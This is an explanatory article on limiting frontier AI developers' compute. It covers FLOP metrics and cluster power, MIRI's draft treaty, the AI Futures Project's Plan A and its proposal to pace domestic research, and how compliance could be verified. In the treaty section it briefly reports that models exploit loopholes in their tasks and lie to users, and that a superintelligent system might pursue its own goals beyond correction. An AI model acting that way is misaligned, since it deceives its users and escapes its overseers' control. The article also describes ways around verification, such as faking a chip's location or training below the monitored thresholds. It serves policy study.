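# Limits on the computing capacity of frontier AI developers, and monitoring training clusters by satellite

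## What computing capacity is and what a limit can apply to

Computing capacity, or compute, is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and their largest sites can draw more electricity than a big city. Some people want to slow or control frontier AI by limiting the chips and buildings that these companies may use. By early December 2026, no government appears to have brought into force a general cap on a developer's total compute, although several laws refer to compute for other purposes. A cap would also need a way to detect violations, such as monitoring training clusters by satellite.

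### From chips to data centres

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces or improves a model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions get better. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations and a chatbot's reply around 10^14. On those figures, one training run takes about as many calculations as a trillion replies.

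Companies use far more compute on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release than on the final training run. The estimates that Ostrovsky cites put final training below 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A rule that covers only the final run misses most of the compute used to develop a model.

The chips are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. They sit in servers along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and the servers stand in racks. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so liquid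 coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Analysts count this outdoor equipment on satellite images to estimate a site's power.

Frontier training is too large for one chip, so developers network many chips into a cluster to work on one job. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes three ways of dividing the work. In tensor parallelism, the chips inside a server share the arithmetic of every layer of the model, which requires the fastest links. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few layers and passes its output to the next chip. In data parallelism, groups of chips train separate copies of the model on different data and then add up their corrections. Data parallelism needs the least communication, so developers use it across the slower links between islands of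 chips.

Part of a training job can run over slow links, so it is hard to say where a cluster ends. Patel and Nishball observed that in 2024 no single building had room for a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and that the phrase usually meant a campus. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in five buildings of around 30 megawatts (MW) each. Meta counts these buildings as one cluster and also as part of a larger cluster of one gigawatt. A rule about clusters would have to state which links join two buildings into one cluster.

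### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations performed. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

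Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the 8-bit figure, 1.979 × 10^15, because most frontier training runs now use that format, as far as its researchers know. A legal text would have to specify the format, because a chip that gains more speed than the H100 does from 8-bit numbers would count as more H100-equivalents under the 8-bit convention than under the 16-bit one.

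Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. They never reach it, because they wait for data, for slower neighbours and for technicians to replace failed parts. Patel and Nishball report that the best large runs of 2024 achieved about 40% of the peak with 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

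100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Patel and Nishball estimate that the same number of chips would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, using 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation. Someone who knew only the chip count and the rough length of a run could therefore misjudge the total number of operations by a factor of two.

An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per chip. Storage, network switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%, which brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 140 MW for the cluster. Patel and Nishball round this up to about 150 MW. This is the IT power, which supplies only the computing hardware. To allow for cooling and electrical losses at peak, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, so the whole site would need between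 168 and 196 MW.

The ratio of 1.4 kilowatts to 10^15 FLOP/s applies to the H100 but to few other chips. Ardestani and colleagues found that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, which they attribute to faster arithmetic, more network bandwidth and larger groups of tightly linked chips. The ratio also depends on the operator's settings. Meta's engineers calculated that a fixed power supply yields the most computing when each GPU runs at 80% of its maximum power, because the power saved can run more GPUs.

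Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest known sites in November 2026 show how much the ratio of compute to power varies. The last column gives that ratio, and the bottom row is the cluster from the example above.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
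| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Example: 100,000 H100s | 140 | 100,000 | 710 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site ranks first by power and third by compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The data center figures are estimates of capacity. A site normally draws less power than its maximum, and its owner may split it among many jobs. A larger site may also exist that nobody has catalogued, since Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%.

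### Four things a rule can limit

A rule can limit the stock of chips, the compute used in one training run, the share of compute that goes to a given use, or the building of facilities. Each would affect a developer differently, as the example of an imaginary company, Alder, shows. Alder has 300,000 H100s at one site and uses half of them to serve customers and half for research. Once a year, it uses 100,000 of the research chips for 90 days to train its next model, which is the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP worked out above. Alder is also building a second site of the same size.

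Suppose a government imposes a capacity cap, a limit on the chips or combined speed that a company may hold or use, and sets it at 200,000 H100-equivalents. Alder must give up 100,000 chips and has no use for its second site, but it can choose which work to cut. It could keep serving every customer and train the new model on the remaining 50,000 chips, which would take 180 days. Or it could take 50,000 chips from customers, stop its experiments during the run, and still finish the model on schedule. The cap would also have to cover rented chips, because AI companies rent much of what they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have rental deals with Oracle, Amazon and others, and that the arrangement for any one data centre is often secret.

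A training-compute threshold applies to each run separately. If the law bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, Alder can keep all its chips and open the second site on time, but its run would reach the limit on the 29th day. Alder could stop the run there or plan a smaller model from the start. Either way, it could use the spare chips to run experiments, serve customers or train several models just under the limit. Experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. The ban does not cover that compute unless the law counts it towards the total.

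A compute allocation rule limits the share of a company's compute that can go to a particular use. Suppose no more than 25% may go to research. Alder's research chips fall from 150,000 to 75,000, and the same training run takes 120 days, with no chips left for experiments while it runs. When the second site opens, Alder has 600,000 chips in total, and a quarter of that is 150,000, as many research chips as it had before the rule. A limit on shares therefore slows a growing company only until its total compute has grown enough to make up for the smaller share. It is also the hardest of the four limits to check by counting hardware, because a count doesn't show what the chips are used for. Ardestani and colleagues point out that Meta's cluster can do either training or inference.

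Under a construction moratorium, a temporary ban on building or connecting new data centres, Alder loses only the second site, and this year's training run goes ahead. Alder can also replace its H100s with chips that do twice as much per watt. On its existing power supply, it would end up with about 600,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the second site would have given it. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion in servers and networking per gigawatt of IT power, the swap would cost about $11 billion. Older buildings do not necessarily prevent the swap. Meta put its GB200s into data centres of its traditional air-cooled design and stood extra cooling racks beside them. A moratorium therefore limits power more directly than it limits compute, and each new generation of chips loosens the limit on compute. A capacity cap would avoid this weakness if it were written in H100-equivalents rather than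 megawatts.

### Why compute attracts regulators

The other main inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, makes the standard case for regulating it. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. A government can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and very few companies can supply them. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. An agreement on chips would therefore need the consent of only a few firms and the governments that regulate them.

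The main weakness Heim and colleagues acknowledge is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. As methods and chips improve, smaller and less conspicuous clusters can reach any fixed level of capability. How much this matters, they argue, depends on whether the danger lies in being ahead or in reaching a particular level. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from a few large developers whom a regulator can watch. That is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about whoever leads the field, but much less so if the worry is a specific capability, such as help with making a weapon, because other developers will reach it a little later with fewer chips.

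Some narrow models need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also warn that controlling access to compute gives officials or companies power they could abuse, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls.

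### What thresholds in present law do

Laws that mention compute mostly use it to classify models. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators must presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists these duties as risk assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously), cybersecurity measures and reporting serious incidents.

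None of this stops anyone from training a larger model. Alder's run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day, and from then on Alder would owe the same duties whether it stopped at 10^26 or went on to 10^27. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider could lose the European market for neglecting its duties, but not for the size of its model.

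In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold, applying reporting requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Pistillo and colleagues, who trace this history, defend thresholds because, although training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model may be, a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it afterwards. They would use thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, and they want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it.

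The European threshold already needs updating. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold although experts and member governments had urged it to. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours. An outdated threshold used as a filter creates extra paperwork for models that may not warrant it, but an outdated cap would forbid those models, so the choice of figure and of who may revise it would matter much more for a cap.

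### The positions and what divides them

States that agree to a cap also need a way to check compliance in a country that may not want inspectors. National technical means are a state's own methods of checking another state's compliance without entering its territory, mainly satellites and other remote sensing. Unlike inspections and company reports, they do not depend on the other side's cooperation.

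Positions on limiting compute fall into roughly five groups. Some people want a treaty that caps the AI clusters of every country. Some would restrict how much compute a company may spend on AI research, and others would halt the construction of new data centres. A fourth group would limit what models can do, but not the number of chips. The last would restrict the chips of foreign rivals but not those of domestic developers. These groups disagree about how much a cap would slow AI, and for how long, as algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability. On verification, they disagree about how precisely satellites can measure a data centre whose location is public, whether they can find an undeclared one, and whether anything visible from orbit can show what the chips inside are doing.

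## Capping every country's AI clusters by treaty

Supporters of a worldwide cap want to prevent, or at least delay, superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs everywhere and put almost all AI chips under inspection. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, another non-profit, would instead pause training briefly and then let it continue at a controlled pace.

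### Why supporters want to bind every country

The case starts with how developers make AI models. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer writing code line by line, produces a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to give answers that the developer tried to block, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. A company can correct such faults after they appear, but people might never get the chance to correct a superintelligent system that pursued goals of its own.

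In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who cite the survey, consider a 10% risk more than enough to justify a halt, since nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The 10% figure comes from an opinion poll, though, not a record of accidents. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could accept the comparison with nuclear safety and still think a halt of several decades would give up too much.

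On this view, restraint by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and describe how far rivals trail the leaders, not how long anyone would take to reach superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the two leading powers, some for security and access to computing and others under threat of sanctions.

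A ban also needs something officials can count, and Heim and colleagues' reasons for regulating chips apply here too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that officials can measure a machine's memory and its links to other machines, which would give a treaty clear benchmarks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain has few entry points.

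Scher and colleagues also reject waiting until the danger is clearer. Nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that can do great harm just by running, a ban on training comes too late, and governments have to police inference as well, which would be far more intrusive. During the delay, chips also spread to more places, and governments may start building secret facilities.

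### Earlier proposals

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap, which would ban the development of any AI system using more than an agreed amount of compute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wanted to build limits into the hardware so that a treaty would depend less on people obeying it. *5 Plan A scenarios*, a list of alternatives to the AI Futures Project's plan, includes a similar idea, in which factories would fit every chip with a monitor that can detect training and a switch that can disable the chip remotely.

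These chips would have to resist tampering by their owners. According to MIRI, the security on today's chips would not stop a well-funded attacker from extracting a chip's private key, the secret code that proves its identity, and using it to fake the chip's location. MIRI's draft treaty therefore starts with human inspectors and leaves tamper-resistant chips for later.

### What MIRI's draft would allow and forbid

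An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Both thresholds are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, while Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier run took a hundred times the Strict Threshold. Alder, the imaginary company training its next model on 100,000 chips, would reach the limit about seven hours into its 90-day run. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit because they think setting it too high could be disastrous. They also expect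 better methods to make a model of 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. Negotiators could change both thresholds.

The draft restricts how people use chips and where they keep them, but doesn't cap a country's total stock. Alder could keep all 300,000 of its chips and go on serving customers with its existing models.

To enforce the cap, the coalition has to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would then gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Some plans track only new chips, on the theory that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Voluntary registration would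 not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they run at 50% of their peak speed, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times Ostrovsky's frontier estimate, would take them almost two thousand years:

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

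5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 1,980 years

The same calculation for the two thresholds, and for a cluster of 100,000 chips, gives these times:

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | 14 days | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | 4 years | 6 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,980 years | 116 days |

The limit of 16 chips makes sense if the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is right. In the middle row, 16 chips need four years to reach that threshold, or about one if they work at full speed with 8-bit numbers, but 1,000 chips would need only 23 days even at half speed with 16-bit numbers. A limit of 1,000 would therefore let anyone break the training ban within a month, unobserved. Scher and colleagues also give a more general reason for caution, that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Critics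 could object that the limit is much too low, since even 1,000 H100s would need 32 years for the run in the bottom row, and a university department with 17 chips would have to move them to a monitored site. But they would have to argue for a higher threshold as well.

Small sites could also train a model together over the internet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. By Ostrovsky's estimate, that would be about 10^23 FLOP, ten times the size at which MIRI's draft requires approval.

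### The ban on research

A treaty that limited only hardware would weaken every year, because algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three annually. After seven years at that rate, 16 H100s running for eleven months could match the result of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and a different approach to AI might need very little compute. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances general AI or would undermine the inspections, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

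Supporters of the treaty's research ban admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be much harder to check than a limit on chips, which they chose because officials can count them. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs the treaty permits use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. These measures might expose a laboratory with a large staff, but they are less likely to expose a few people with a new idea and 16 legal chips.

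### Enforcement and duration

The coalition would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that do not join, and would respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues do not name a weapon, but they compare this step with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so it could include sabotage or force.

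The halt would last until the dangers had passed, possibly for decades. The conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI do what people want) and wide agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on AI to do this research during a shorter pause, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be safe to rely on. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty.

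Some people would go further and get rid of the hardware. While the chips exist, a country that left the treaty could start training almost at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to react. Scher and colleagues recognise this advantage but would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. A commenter on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggested a slower method, which is to stop making the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, then shut down the existing ones and let the stock of fast chips wear out. Either way, a hidden cluster would become more valuable as legal ones disappeared.

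### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in disaster. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project calls its new plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes wise choices and other governments follow their interests. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

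hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the order of events: each country declares its compute, all new training stops, and after long negotiations training resumes under joint rules. The timetable in the table comes from the AI Futures Project, its supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan*, and Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author.

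| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Large-scale AI research and development stops for about six months |
| 2030 | The infrastructure for monitoring is ready |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored sites, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at the level of the best human experts, and these AIs work on alignment |
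| 2040 | Governments give AIs they are sure of the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of the data centres. Under its plan, they would move these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. Auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went there too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The group thinks that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

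Monitored sites would be either inference or research data centres. Inference data centres could run only approved models, and only those models' outputs could leave the building. Research data centres could train new models, under much closer watch. Engineers would convert ordinary data centres into inference data centres by installing retrofit kits that permit inference but block training. Kokotajlo wants companies to develop such kits. Rodriguez and Cox report his estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander estimates that the technology is one or two years away, so a president could not yet have ordered it in July 2026.

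The two plans disagree most sharply about research. MIRI would ban it, while the AI Futures Project would publish nearly all of it: algorithms, code and experimental results. Only the models' weights (the numbers set during training) and some other sensitive data would not be published. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a very rough estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would then leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites and could not leave. The project accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Publishing would let outside experts check a company's safety claims, and companies would gain little from racing to find better algorithms because their rivals would see them at once.

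One critic in the discussion with the AI Futures Project answered that free publication has driven most progress in AI, and that someone may publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions if the political will appeared, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant said a problem with secrecy was that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and learned of such a method, both governments could run it in secret. Each side's argument depends on how much future progress will need large clusters, which is unsettled.

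Both plans differ from a simple capacity cap. Plan A would let the world's compute grow, using tradable limits on compute to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Another participant in the same discussion preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### Destroying data centres to enforce a deal

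If the Plan A deal failed after several years, companies would resume racing with ten or perhaps a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, and the race would be faster than the one the deal prevented. Kokotajlo therefore wants both sides to be able to destroy every data centre built after the deal began. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, lists two ways to enforce such a treaty. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres abroad, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example, where its rival could destroy them without bloodshed or an attack on its territory. If one government cheated and the other punished it, both would lose their new compute.

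The idea resembles the older one of mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's dangerous project without any treaty. Its supporters argue that no country could then build superintelligence alone, so development would have to follow terms that other countries accept. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI ...* observes that this works only if the threat of sabotage is credible. Kill switches would make the threat easier to carry out, but a government would still have to be willing to give up its own data centres in return.

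*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, argues that governments would not know when to use the switch. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can see it. To identify a dangerous AI project, governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. Governments could also use the switch for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres, and American leaders would foresee this before they signed. An unstable leader could use the switch for no good reason.

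### Whether two rivals would keep the deal

In the scenario, China signs the treaty because by 2029 the United States is ahead in both AI and compute, its lead is growing, and an enforced tie would suit Beijing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders would see their position this way. The American lead in models is about eight months, while China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A confident government might not agree to one of the most invasive treaties in history over a gap that small.

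One of the plan's authors replied that the argument does weaken if China catches up, but that the United States would then have more reason to sign. This is true, but if governments negotiate because they fear losing the race, whatever makes one of them more willing to sign makes the other less willing. A deal would be more secure if both governments feared losing control of AI no matter who built it, which is the fear that MIRI hopes to spread.

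A signed deal would still need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators are happy to allow it, American ones are alarmed, and the President and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties exist to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures do. Kokotajlo's team considered adding more structure and decided against it. The author who replied said they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness combined with deterrence would still be better than no deal. MIRI's draft leaves less to dispute because any training run above 10^24 FLOP breaks the treaty, however risky anyone thinks it is. But the council can change that number, and the same two governments would have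 to agree on the change.

The history of arms control is only somewhat reassuring. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. MIRI's halt might have to last longer than that, and it would forbid a technology with far more commercial value than a warhead. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

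### Whether verification can do without trust

Both plans assume that each government will suspect the other of cheating. *AI 2040 transparency plan* therefore requires "trustless" verification, in which each side can confirm how the other uses its compute without relying on its claims.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how inspections might work without exposing trade secrets. The company under inspection keeps the full record of what its chips did and gives the inspector only hashes, short codes calculated from each piece of the record. If the company later altered a piece, its code would no longer match. The inspector can pick pieces at random, and the company must enter them into a secure computer that reveals only what both sides agreed on in advance. Other machines repeat the calculations to catch tampering. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, apart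 from some analog parts that both can examine.

Inspections would catch a company that falsified its records but miss a cluster that never produced any, because inspectors first have to know where the chips are. To find them, they depend on sales records, informants and intelligence.

*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians ...* argues that governments need not wait for such devices, because American and Chinese inspectors could already work inside the laboratories and read messages, work logs and code. Each government would then have to let its main rival's officials read the confidential files of its most valuable companies, which the more sophisticated devices are meant to avoid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers call themselves cautious optimists, thinks that governments can verify some things today and, with investment, could verify many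 more within a few years. It doubts that industry's own work will reach the level of security that states demand in arms control.

Ordinary users would also have to trust somebody, because nearly all business and much of private life in Plan A's world would pass through monitored inference data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would reserve at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, for consumer services that keep no record of what people ask. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and up to 100 billion would offer none. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with far more private inference, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI.

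Monitoring would not have to reach people's own devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from the plan that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could organise that in secret. The privacy of what people send to a data centre is harder to protect. The US and Chinese governments would each have a strong reason to check the other's chips, but if one of them read its own citizens' messages, the other would lose nothing under the deal.

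## Limiting how much compute a company may spend on AI research

A government can slow down the AI developers in its own territory even if other countries won't sign a treaty. It could regulate how developers use their chips, without limiting the total number, so that more serve customers and fewer are used to develop the next model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out a detailed version in August 2026, a few weeks after the group's Plan A, which put an international deal first.

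The proposal responds to a July open letter in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI advances. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and they disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

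A rule on how companies use their chips needs no foreign government's consent. Under such a rule, companies can keep selling access to the models they already have. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic limit to slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy or steal. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* both argue that the United States could probably stay ahead under such a limit.

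### From a full pause to minimum shares

The plan starts with a pause, during which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle any chips those customers did not need. Nobody could train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose the pause with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until more selective rules are ready. The government could skip the pause if dangerous capabilities still seemed far off.

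Training would then resume under two minimums. Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. It could also donate the safety share to non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, the experiments, training runs and automated research that make models more powerful. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, to limit the harm if companies spent it all on capabilities instead, and would rise once the arrangement was producing useful safety work. Officials would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

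The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would do good today, but all want to try moderate ones now. Later stages of the plan, such as a waiting period before a new model may help with AI research, limit models rather than chips.

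### The minimums applied to one company

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, has grown to 1 million H100-equivalents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives an example of how a company might divide its compute today. The table applies those percentages to Alder and compares the results with the two stages of the August plan. The figures for the last stage assume Alder does no more than the minimums require.

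| Use of chips | Before any rule | Pause | Minimums of 70% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 190,000 | up to 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 40,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Other, including misuse filters and idle chips | 130,000 | the remainder | 0 |

Suppose Alder uses a quarter of its capabilities compute to train its next model and the rest for experiments. Before the rule, 160,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. Under the minimums, 12,500 chips would need 231 days. Alder would also have 37,500 chips for experiments instead of 480,000, so it would probably have fewer good ideas to use in the run.

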